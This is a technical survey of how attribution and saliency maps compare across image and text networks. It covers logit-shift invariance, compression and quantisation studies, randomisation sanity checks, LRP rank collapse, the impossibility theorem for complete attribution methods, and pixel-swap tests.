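
For example, suppose a network's score for "horse" is $x_1$ and its score for "car" is $-x_1$. Adding $10x_2$ to both scores changes the gradient of the "horse" score from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 10)$. The cosine between the two gradients is 0.10, and $x_2$ now dominates the map, although it has no effect on either probability.

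*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. An altered version of the network gave the same probabilities, but heatmaps computed from its class scores highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. The argument also applies to LRP and DeepLIFT, which also divide up the class score.

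The simplest remedy is to attribute the difference between two scores, such as "horse" minus "car", because $u$ cancels. Both networks must then use the same pair of classes. Attributing the logarithm of the probability also works:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla S_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j = \sum_j p_j\,(\nabla S_i - \nabla S_j).$$

This is a weighted average of score differences, with the most weight on classes with high predicted probability. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes two similar versions of LRP, which subtract the relevance of the other classes from that of the target. For a method that is linear in the target, such as gradient × input, this subtraction removes $u$ if the subtracted weights sum to 1.

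The gradient of a log-probability can become very small when a network is very confident. If $p_i$ is 0.9999 and there are two classes, the gradient of $\log p_i$ is 0.0001 times the gradient of the score difference. The cosine ignores that factor, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate such small gradients. Using the gradient of the score difference instead avoids this problem.

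Simonyan and colleagues' reason for preferring class scores to probabilities is fair if the question is what the network uses as evidence for a horse, regardless of the other classes. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't prevent two networks from ending up with different $u$.

Srinivas and Fleuret therefore ask why class-score gradients look meaningful at all. They suggest that the scores also reflect how typical an image is of each class, and they trained networks on CIFAR-100 to strengthen or weaken this property. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. Gradients from the networks with the property strengthened were better at identifying unimportant pixels. They even identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

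That result matters for any comparison with an ordinary network. If network B's map is better than network A's own map at predicting which pixels A can do without, a low similarity between the two maps is poor evidence that A and B rely on different pixels. The test is lenient, though, because any map that marks the background as unimportant will do fairly well on most classifiers.

Developers can also deliberately train networks to show misleading maps while keeping their predictions nearly the same.

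### Nearly equal is not enough

The proof of invariance requires the two functions to be exactly equal. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast ripple to a function to show how little one can conclude when the functions are only nearly equal. Adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the output by at most 0.001 but changes the gradient by up to 10.

Blanking out a region is much less prone to this problem. If two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.001 on every image, including the edited ones, the effects of blanking out a region differ by at most 0.002. Two networks can therefore have very different gradient maps and still respond almost identically to edits.

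Compressed networks are the main practical case of two networks having nearly the same function. Developers shrink a network so that it fits on a phone or in a car, and they usually check only that it still predicts well. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared Grad-CAM maps before and after compression. They either distilled VGG16 into student networks with fewer channels or pruned its weights and trained it further. For Pascal VOC, they used only images that each network classified correctly.

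| Compression | Data | Performance before and after (%) | Cosine with the original's maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1/2 of the channels | Pascal VOC | 91.8 → 83.8 | 0.71 |
| Distilled, 1/4 of the channels | Pascal VOC | 91.8 → 81.3 | 0.65 |
| Distilled, 1/8 of the channels | Pascal VOC | 91.8 → 76.9 | 0.56 |
| 97% of weights pruned | Pascal VOC | 91.8 → 87.4 | 0.79 |
| 90% of weights pruned | ImageNet | 73.4 → 70.4 | 0.93 |
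| 60% of weights pruned | ImageNet | 73.4 → 73.3 | 0.98 |

Performance is mean average precision for Pascal VOC and accuracy for ImageNet. On Pascal VOC, where the maps changed a lot, performance also fell by 4 to 15 points. In the one case where performance held steady, the maps barely changed. The table therefore doesn't support Park and colleagues' claim that compression can ruin a network's maps "even with matched performance". Restricting the comparison to correctly classified images doesn't make the networks equal, because a weaker network may get the same image right for different reasons or with less confidence.

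The two datasets aren't directly comparable either. Most ImageNet photographs have one object in the centre, which Park and colleagues think makes the maps easier to preserve. The distilled students also started from random weights, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between retrained networks. Retraining the full-size network would have shown how much of the difference this variation explains.

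The smallest student's maps did get worse by an outside standard. Their highest point fell on the right object in only 67% of images, compared with 80% for the original's maps. When the team added a penalty for departing from the original's maps, the student's figure rose to 79%, the cosine rose from 0.56 to 0.84, and precision improved by 4 points. A student of that size can evidently have maps much closer to the original's, but ordinary distillation doesn't produce them.

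### Quantised networks

Quantisation is a cleaner test because it stores each weight with fewer bits and needs no retraining. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) quantised the weights of five image networks from 32 bits to 8 and to 4. The networks classified images as pizza or steak, or as bikes or bicycles, and the paper reports only a marginal loss of accuracy. The table gives the mean correlation between the maps of the quantised and original networks.

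| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The architecture mattered more than the number of bits. EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits changed far more than DenseNet161 at 4 bits. Rabbi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kerkouri and colleagues that also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive to quantisation, in that case during training.

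But similar accuracy doesn't mean the function stayed the same. On one example image, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 at 8 bits. With two classes, 0.54 is close to chance, so the output changed a lot even though the label didn't. LIME's random sampling may also account for some of the low correlations. Running LIME twice on the unquantised EfficientNet-B0 would show how much.

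Rabbi and colleagues also removed the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the fall in confidence, then did the reverse by restoring them. The quantised networks' maps did about as well on these tests as the originals' maps. They take this to mean that quantisation did not noticeably change which features drive the predictions, but elsewhere they say that the quantised EfficientNet-B0's evidence has almost no correlation with the original's. These tests can't settle which claim is right, because each map is tested only on its own network. Similar scores could come from accurate maps of two networks that rely on different regions, or from uninformative maps of two networks that rely on the same regions.

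The results for images that only the quantised network misclassified are also ambiguous. The two networks' Grad-CAM maps had negative average correlations on these images, from −0.63 to −0.05, and Rabbi and colleagues conclude that the quantised networks had shifted to different regions. But if each map was computed for the class its own network predicted, one might show evidence for "pizza" and the other for "steak", which would tend to be in different places even if the network had hardly changed. Mapping the difference between the same two class scores in both networks would remove the ambiguity.

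The evidence for language models is less direct. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counts the hidden units that contribute noticeably to answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Quantisation raised the count in the smaller Phi-2 and lowered it in the larger Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. Such counts can change even if the model relies on the same words, since a computation once done by one unit can be spread across many.

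## When networks with different functions get similar maps

People usually compare maps hoping to find related networks, so false agreement is the error most likely to mislead them. Perfect agreement proves that two networks compute the same function only under conditions that no probe set meets.

### What equal gradients prove

If two networks have the same gradient at every point of a connected input space, they compute the same function up to a constant. (A space is connected if one can get from any point to any other without leaving it, as one can between two images by fading one into the other.) Let $h = f - g$. The gradient of $h$ is zero everywhere, so along any path $x(t)$ from image $a$ to image $b$,

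$$h(b) - h(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla h(x(t)) \cdot x'(t)\, dt = 0.$$

A ReLU network has no gradient at points where a unit switches on or off, but its output doesn't jump there, so the conclusion still holds.

A cosine of 1 at every point proves less, because the cosine ignores the length of the gradient. The gradients of $x_1 + x_2$ and $e^{x_1 + x_2}$ always point in the same direction. Both functions rank all inputs in the same order, but their outputs differ.

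Agreement on a finite probe set proves much less still. For example, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 1 - \cos(2\pi x)$ have the same value and the same gradient at every whole number, but at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is 0.5 and $g$ is 2.5. Probing only whole numbers would show perfect agreement, however many were tried. A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region of the input space, so 1,000 photographs give the gradients for at most 1,000 regions.

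*ModelGiF* defines a network's gradient field over the whole input space, which would determine the network's outputs up to a constant. In practice, the method samples the field only along straight lines to its probe images. If two networks' accumulated gradients are equal everywhere along a line, their outputs change by the same amounts along it. The networks can still differ on any image off the lines.

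### Opposite scores with identical saliency

A score $S$ and its negative have the same saliency map, since $|\partial S/\partial x_i| = |\partial(-S)/\partial x_i|$. Suppose two networks diagnose skin lesions from the sign of a single score, and one was trained with the labels swapped. If their scores are exact negatives of each other, the networks disagree about every lesion, yet their saliency maps have a cosine similarity of 1, while their signed gradients have a cosine similarity of −1.

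Both networks do rely on the same pixels, so the saliency maps mislead only someone who concludes that the networks have the same function.

### Where the evidence lies, but not what it is

Two networks can also use the same pixels to measure different properties. For example, suppose the input is a patch of two RGB pixels, side by side. Network A measures colour by subtracting the total blue from the total red. Network B detects a vertical edge by subtracting the right pixel's brightness from the left pixel's, where brightness is the sum of the three channels.

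| Gradient (red, green, blue) | Left pixel | Right pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Network A (colour) | (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Network B (edge) | (1, 1, 1) | (−1, −1, −1) |

Simonyan and colleagues score a colour pixel by its largest absolute gradient across the channels. This score is 1 for both pixels in both networks, so the saliency maps are identical. The two networks' full signed gradients have a cosine similarity of 0, so keeping the signs and channels distinguishes the networks. But shrinking the maps or comparing them by region can remove the distinction again, as with the sheep's wool and outline.

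The same ambiguity arises in medicine. *Signal or noise?*, which evaluates attribution methods on electrocardiograms, points out that a highlighted T-wave (the bump at the end of each heartbeat's trace) could reflect the wave's height, its shape or the QT interval, a span of time that ends with the T-wave. Networks that measure different features could therefore highlight the same part of the trace. In that study, the maps of networks retrained for the same task had an average correlation of only 0.52, so a moderate correlation is hard to interpret.

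### Destroying the learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods on pairs of networks known to have different functions. They computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random ones, and computed the maps again. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the networks' weights in two ways. The cascading version started at the output and worked back towards the input, comparing the maps after each step. The independent version randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. The paper randomised its largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. The others were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

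Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which resembles the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps throughout. So did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM.

In the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, and the scores that ignore signs stayed fairly high. But the rank correlation of the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

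Another test by Adebayo and colleagues comes closer to comparing two trained networks. They trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and it did no better than chance on new images. With gradient × input and integrated gradients, many attributions had different signs from those in the properly trained network's maps, but the digit was still clearly visible in both networks' maps. An analyst judging the maps by eye could mistake the network trained on shuffled labels for a properly trained one.

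### Why multiplying by the input leaves the image visible

To see how much agreement the shared image can create in gradient × input maps, suppose two networks' gradients are independent Gaussian noise, and the image is a white digit on black that covers a fifth of the pixels. If black is 0 and white is 1, both maps are zero on the same four fifths of the image. The expected scores are:

| Score | Signed maps | Absolute maps |
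|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.64 |
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0.58 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0 | 0.98 |

A rank correlation of 0.98 is almost no evidence here that the two networks rely on related inputs, because it comes from the shared black background. Subtracting the mean lowers it only to 0.58, although the same step would bring the correlation of unrelated saliency maps to about 0. Keeping the signs of the attributions removes the effect entirely. Song and colleagues' 2019 formula keeps the signs for gradient × input, so the shared image alone can't explain the similarities they found.

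In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the image's structure into the map whatever the network's weights. They report that the conclusions for images do not transfer directly to text. This may be because text networks receive each word as a list of mostly nonzero numbers, with no equivalent of a black background, where pixel values are zero.

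However, even an untrained network's gradients can show the edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In a uniform region, either all nine are active or none are, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs from its surroundings.

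### Rules that make the upper layers irrelevant

Some propagation rules give maps that barely depend on a network's upper layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains why. The positive-only LRP rule (the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0) multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The upper layers can then change only the scale or sign of the map.

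A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in that layer. We start once with all the relevance on the left unit and once with all of it on the right.

| Layers passed | Starting on the left | Starting on the right | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
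| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.72 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.95 |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.99 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

Negative entries can prevent this. If each layer instead applied the rotation matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the two vectors would stay perpendicular through any number of layers.

Sixt and colleagues used the positive-only rule to explain a VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" on one photograph. The two maps were almost identical, even though the scores are different functions. The researchers also started the backward pass from random relevance vectors and measured the cosine similarity between the results. For most of the modified rules, it reached at least 0.99.

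Which kind of LRP someone uses therefore matters a great deal:

| Method | Does the map become independent of the upper layers? |
|---|---|
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | Yes, by the theorem |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in the experiments |
| LRP, α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| ε-LRP in the dense layers, αβ in the convolutional layers | Partly |
| ε-LRP with ε near zero | No |
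| DeepLIFT | No |

The fourth row describes a common compromise, which the histopathology study also used. On VGG-16, the dense layers could still strengthen or weaken regions of the map but could not change the details. The compromise didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50.

The abstract of *When Explanations Lie* lists LRP among the methods that fail, but the paper's analysis exempts ε-LRP because it equals gradient × input in ReLU networks. DeepLIFT does not fail, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it passes them back toward the input. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too.

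They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers changed. But in their own tests, the maps were still insensitive to the later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) instead interprets such maps as showing the information in the input that the network uses, rather than each pixel's importance. Under either interpretation, close agreement between two networks' maps is weak evidence that the networks make the same decisions.

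Maps that trace outlines can also hide what a network uses. Sixt and colleagues note that modified propagation rules tend to highlight contours, while image networks often rely more on texture. Earlier research found that networks misclassify an image of a cat's shape filled with an elephant's texture. Two networks that use different textures could therefore both seem to use the animal's outline.

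### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map can stay similar after a network is randomised because of the choice of task, even if the attribution method is not faulty. For example, a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network may respond to it just as a trained one does. Both maps should then highlight the digit. Many ImageNet photographs have the same weakness because they show a single object in the centre.

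Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name which shape, if any, had been added. Each reached 99% accuracy. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. Its accuracy was about 77%.

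In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the object that mattered for the task, and the maps looked different from a random network's. For the paired photographs, an ImageNet network without further training highlighted both halves, while the network with further training highlighted only the relevant one. They judged most of this by eye, so the experiments don't give a floor for any score. The results do suggest that images with several objects would make a better probe set. Networks for different tasks are more likely to differ on those images, since they may all correctly highlight the same place on a lone centred object.

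Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of these researchers helped develop LRP, and some LRP variants do badly on these tests.

One objection to the randomisation test is that a method returning random noise for every image would do extremely well, because its maps before and after randomisation would have almost no similarity. Noisy gradients benefit in the same way. In occlusion tests, which replace the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and record how far the output falls, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Low similarity between the maps of unrelated networks is therefore not enough to recommend a method, because noise also lowers the highest similarity that the maps of related networks can reach.

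The other objection is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour intact. The partly randomised network computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part with its learned weights and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, whatever $g$ is. An accurate map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomisation.

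Large activations in $\phi$ also tend to dominate after randomisation. Suppose a random unit receives two groups with the same number of activations, but one group's activations are ten times as strong. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is about 3%. Skip connections preserve even more of the original activations because they carry them past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 class scores still correlated clearly with the originals, so similar maps were the correct result.

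They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. Neither reply disputes that a map should depend on the network it explains.

### Revised tests

Some researchers changed the maps instead of the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) uses the gradients of all the class scores to make the classes compete for each pixel, then removes the pixels that the chosen class loses. With this change, gradient × input and LRP both pass. When two networks are compared, it also makes each network's map of a "horse" score depend on the other classes that network was trained to recognize.

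Later studies differ in which weights they randomise. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes randomising whole networks, single layers, and layers in sequence from the top or the bottom. Binder and colleagues expect the bottom-up order to behave differently, because it destroys the strong early activations that survive a top-down test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random and, as a separate check, shuffles the image's pixels.

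The choice of score matters just as much. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 and compared the maps from SplitLRP, an LRP variant, before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, but their structural similarity was only about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. It instead uses the rank correlation of absolute scores and a measure of local edge directions. That rank correlation can be high just because two maps share a blank background.

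*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that the recipes that compare networks by cosine can mislead. The paper randomised all the weights of an image transformer and found a cosine of 0.963 between the network's built-in attribution maps before and after. Yet the rank correlation across patches was negative, and only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth of one map were also in the top tenth of the other, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine was high because both maps were smooth and had no negative scores, even though they highlighted different patches.

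*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of weather and other Earth systems, adds a useful control by comparing the trained model's map with the random model's map, and each map with the input. It prefers the Pearson correlation because the many scores near zero would inflate the rank correlation.

The same design works for two trained networks. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between their maps, and $r_{AX}$ and $r_{BX}$ are each map's correlation with the image, the partial correlation

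$$\frac{r_{AB} - r_{AX}\, r_{BX}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AX}^2)(1 - r_{BX}^2)}}$$

estimates how much agreement remains after removing each map's linear resemblance to the image. With $r_{AB} = 0.6$ and both of the others at 0.7, only 0.22 remains. For absolute maps, which tend to follow edges, an edge-detected version of the image would be a better choice of $X$ than the raw brightness.

### The impossibility theorem

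Even a method that depends on all of a network's weights can give the same map to networks that behave differently. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores sum to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline (or its average, if there are several baselines).
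- **Linearity.** If a network's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question, and the networks to be able to compute simple piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks can.

The three functions below each take a single feature $x$, and all equal 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 2$. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to be 1 for all three functions.

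| Function | Effect of raising $x$ slightly from 2 | Any complete method | Gradient × input | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,\, x - 1)$ | Output rises | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\min(x,\, 3 - x)$ | Output falls | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| $\min(x,\, 1)$ | No change | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a test uses only the score to report "rising" or "falling". If it reports "rising" 80% of the time for the first function, it must also report "rising" 80% of the time for the second, where that is wrong, because the scores are the same. No such test can do better than guessing on both functions. The theorem extends this to any number of features and any two local behaviours, because a network's output can vary between the baseline and the input in whatever way produces the required scores.

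Functions that agree around an input can also get different scores. The functions $\max(0,\, x - 1)$ and $x - 1$ are equal for every $x$ above 1, but at $x = 2$ they get scores of 1 and 2 because they differ at the baseline.

The theorem means that two networks can have identical integrated gradients or SHAP maps on a photograph and still respond in opposite ways to every small change in it. The theorem applies to one input at a time. More probe images would rule out some pairs of networks, but one can repeat the construction at each new pixel value, though this makes the function more jagged.

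Complete maps still carry some information despite the theorem. In the table, a score of 1 correctly gives the effect of moving $x$ from 0 to 2. An auditor may want to know what happens when a feature returns to its baseline value. The theorem doesn't cover that change, although interactions between features can make the scores wrong about it too.

The result also concerns the worst case, and the scores may be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in nearly every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which have tiny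 effects, so they are weak evidence about whether maps can identify important regions.

### Whether the theorem reaches saliency and ε-LRP

The theorem doesn't cover saliency, because saliency scores don't sum to the change in output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. In the table, saliency correctly separates the third function from the first two, but it can't separate those two from each other because it drops the gradient's sign.

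ε-LRP with the bias in the denominator is outside it as well, because its scores match those of gradient × input and need not sum to the change in output either. In the table it would return 2, −2 and 0. If the bias is left out, ε-LRP returns 1 for all three functions and has the same problem as the complete methods.

DeepLIFT is complete by design, but it doesn't satisfy the linearity condition for every network because its scores depend on how the network computes a function. If a network processes each feature in a separate branch and adds the results, though, each feature's DeepLIFT score is the change in its branch's output. DeepLIFT therefore also returns 1 for all three functions, so networks of this kind can have identical DeepLIFT maps but respond in opposite ways to small input changes.

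Being outside the theorem protects saliency and ε-LRP only for changes too small to switch any ReLUs.

### Other causes of agreement

Even accurate maps can agree for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned to do. Both maps may highlight edges in the image, as the random filter shows, or both may favour the centre. Photographers tend to put the subject there, and convolutional networks may add to the bias. When a 3 × 3 filter slides over an image without padding, it covers a corner pixel in one position and an interior pixel in nine. Central pixels therefore have more ways to affect the output, whatever the filter's weights.

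Two networks with the same architecture share such tendencies, and in Song and colleagues' comparison, networks of similar design grouped together even within one task. Common pretraining can have a stronger effect. Many developers start from the same ImageNet network and train only its upper layers. Binder and colleagues' argument about $g(\phi(x))$ then applies to two trained networks. Neither can use information that the shared lower layers discard, even if one grades fruit and the other reads X-rays. *ModelGiF* holds that a good distance measure should detect how close a fine-tuned network is to its source. That helps in tracing copies but can mislead a developer looking for related tasks.

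Each of these causes needs its own control:

| Shared cause | Comparison that measures its effect |
|---|---|
| Edges and brightness | Each network's map with the image itself |
| Centre bias | The two networks' maps of different images |
| Architecture | Networks of the same design, trained on shuffled labels |
| Pretraining | Networks fine-tuned from the same start on shuffled labels |

Untrained networks are a poor baseline for comparing two networks with common pretraining. Untrained networks lack the shared lower layers, so using them would set the baseline similarity too low and make the two tasks look more related than they are.

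Shared noise in the data is another cause. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that gradients, LRP, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise. Suppose two sensors measure unrelated quantities $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the same electrical hum $n$ affects both. A third sensor picks up only the hum, faintly:

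$$x_1 = s_1 + n, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + n, \qquad x_3 = 0.1\,n.$$

One network recovers $s_1$ as $x_1 - 10x_3$, and another recovers $s_2$ as $x_2 - 10x_3$. Their gradients are $(1, 0, -10)$ and $(0, 1, -10)$, with a cosine of 0.99. Both maps are accurate, and both networks rely on the third sensor, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ are unrelated. Comparing the two networks' maps of different inputs would also give 0.99, showing that the agreement doesn't depend on the input.

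## Checking a verdict by changing the inputs

The controls for edges, centre bias, architecture and pretraining all compare maps with other maps, so they can't detect an error that every map contains. One can test shared reliance directly by changing the features and running both networks again. The impossibility theorem limits only what anyone can infer from the scores, so it doesn't apply to this test.

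### The swap test

To check their attribution maps of the Fisher model, Bach and colleagues replaced regions of each image with random content, in order from highest to lowest attribution, and recorded how far the class score fell. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order, so the maps did highlight regions that the classifier used.

The swap test tries one network's ranking on a second network as well:

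1. Compute network A's map of a photograph and select the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%.
2. Remove those pixels, run both networks on the result, and record how far each one's confidence in its original answer falls.
3. Remove the same number of random pixels and subtract the fall that this causes.
4. Repeat the procedure with network B's map.

B's result is informative only if A's confidence clearly falls. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested networks on WM-811K, a dataset of defect patterns on silicon wafers. Removing the 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels ranked highest by a small vision transformer's maps lowered its confidence by 0.36, 0.49 and 0.59. For a ResNet with Grad-CAM maps, confidence fell by only 0.03 to 0.14. If that ResNet were network A, a small fall in B's confidence would be uninformative, since A hardly needs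 those pixels either.

Step 4 matters because one network can rely on the other's top feature without the reverse being true. Suppose A computes $x_1$ and B computes $x_1 + 3x_2$, and both inputs are 1. Removing A's top feature, $x_1$, lowers both outputs by 1. Removing B's top feature, $x_2$, lowers B's output by 3 and leaves A's unchanged.

Results are harder to interpret when a network has redundant evidence. If B computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the same input, removing either feature alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. So if removing the pixels A relies on doesn't change B's output, B may ignore those pixels or may have a substitute for them.

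The reverse test keeps the top pixels and removes everything else. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) did this with a vision transformer (ViT-S/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny). For each network, they searched for a small mask of pixels that preserved its output, then tried the mask on the other network. The table gives the average probability of the correct class, in percent, when only 10% of the pixels remain.

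| Pixels kept | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Mask made for the ViT | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| Mask made for the ConvNeXt | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| Top pixels by integrated gradients, ViT | 28.3 | 28.1 |
| Top pixels by integrated gradients, ConvNeXt | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6 | 43.9 |
| A square in the centre | 13.5 | 17.4 |

On the ConvNeXt, its own mask beat random pixels by 23.8 points and the ViT's mask beat them by 9.7, about 41% as much. On the ViT, the ConvNeXt's mask did slightly better than the ViT's own, but this small difference is probably noise, because the averages cover only 100 images and have standard errors of about 3 to 4 points.

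Masks that work on both networks are compatible with Trędowicz and colleagues' conclusion that different architectures often rely on different sufficient evidence. A photograph of a dog can contain several regions that are each enough to recognise it, so two networks may each recognise the dog from the other's region while normally using different ones. The keep version therefore supports only the conclusion that B *can* use A's pixels, which is weaker than the conclusion the removal version supports.

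Beating random pixels is also an easy test for networks with the same task. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) scored one transformer's SHAP maps on another transformer of nearly equal accuracy, and the maps beat random ones on every measure. Comparison with B's own map, as in the 41% above, is a harder test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) made that comparison with a network trained to produce maps for one vision transformer. On a second transformer, the network's maps were worse at identifying the pixels that mattered, but a short adjustment to the second transformer recovered most of the loss. So only part of what those maps showed was common to both transformers.

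### What to put in the holes

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else. A grey patch makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data, and the network may lose confidence because the picture is unfamiliar. This may also affect the two networks differently. If A's developers pasted grey squares over its training photographs, a common way to make networks more robust, such squares will affect A less than they affect B, regardless of what they cover. Subtracting the effect of random removal corrects for some of this.

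The shape of the hole can also reveal the answer, since cutting out every pixel of a horse leaves a horse-shaped hole. To avoid both problems, Trędowicz and colleagues used a method called ROAD, which fills each removed pixel by blending its neighbours and adding noise. However, ROAD introduced its own bias, because it can rebuild much of the photograph from an even scatter of pixels but little from a compact square. This helps explain why random pixels beat integrated gradients in three of the table's four comparisons. It also makes random pixels a poor control for a compact mask. Using A's mask from a different photograph as the control would keep the size and clumping the same.

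*Activation-Deactivation* (2025) switches off the parts of a convolutional network that respond to the removed pixels, instead of filling those pixels with other values. The paper tested how often pixels that were enough for one model were also enough for another, and the rate was consistently higher with this method than with filling. The apparent overlap between two networks therefore depends partly on how the pixels are removed, and a result is safer if it holds under two or three ways of filling.

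Retraining deals more thoroughly with the problem that altered images are unfamiliar to the network. Researchers remove the top-ranked pixels from every training image, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because this network has learned from altered images, a fall in accuracy reflects missing information.

However, retraining produces a different network from the one under audit. Suppose A recognises horses only by the copyright tag. If we cut the tag from every photograph and retrain, the new network can learn to use the horse's outline and be just as accurate. The unchanged accuracy would show that the task can be done without the tag, even though A depended on it.

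*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) illustrates how accurate a retrained network can be when most of the image is removed. The team used one network to choose 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 pixels, and trained networks of other designs on only those pixels. These networks reached 92% to 95% accuracy. The choice of pixels may have carried information about the class, because a trained classifier guided it. Whether or not it did, high accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the original networks relied on the same pixels.

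### Planting a cue

Another approach is to build networks that are known in advance to rely on particular inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how Bastings and colleagues do this for text. They insert words that give away the label, confirm that the trained model uses them, and then check whether its attribution map ranks them near the top. Human annotations can't replace this test, because they record what a person would use as evidence, and the model may use something else.

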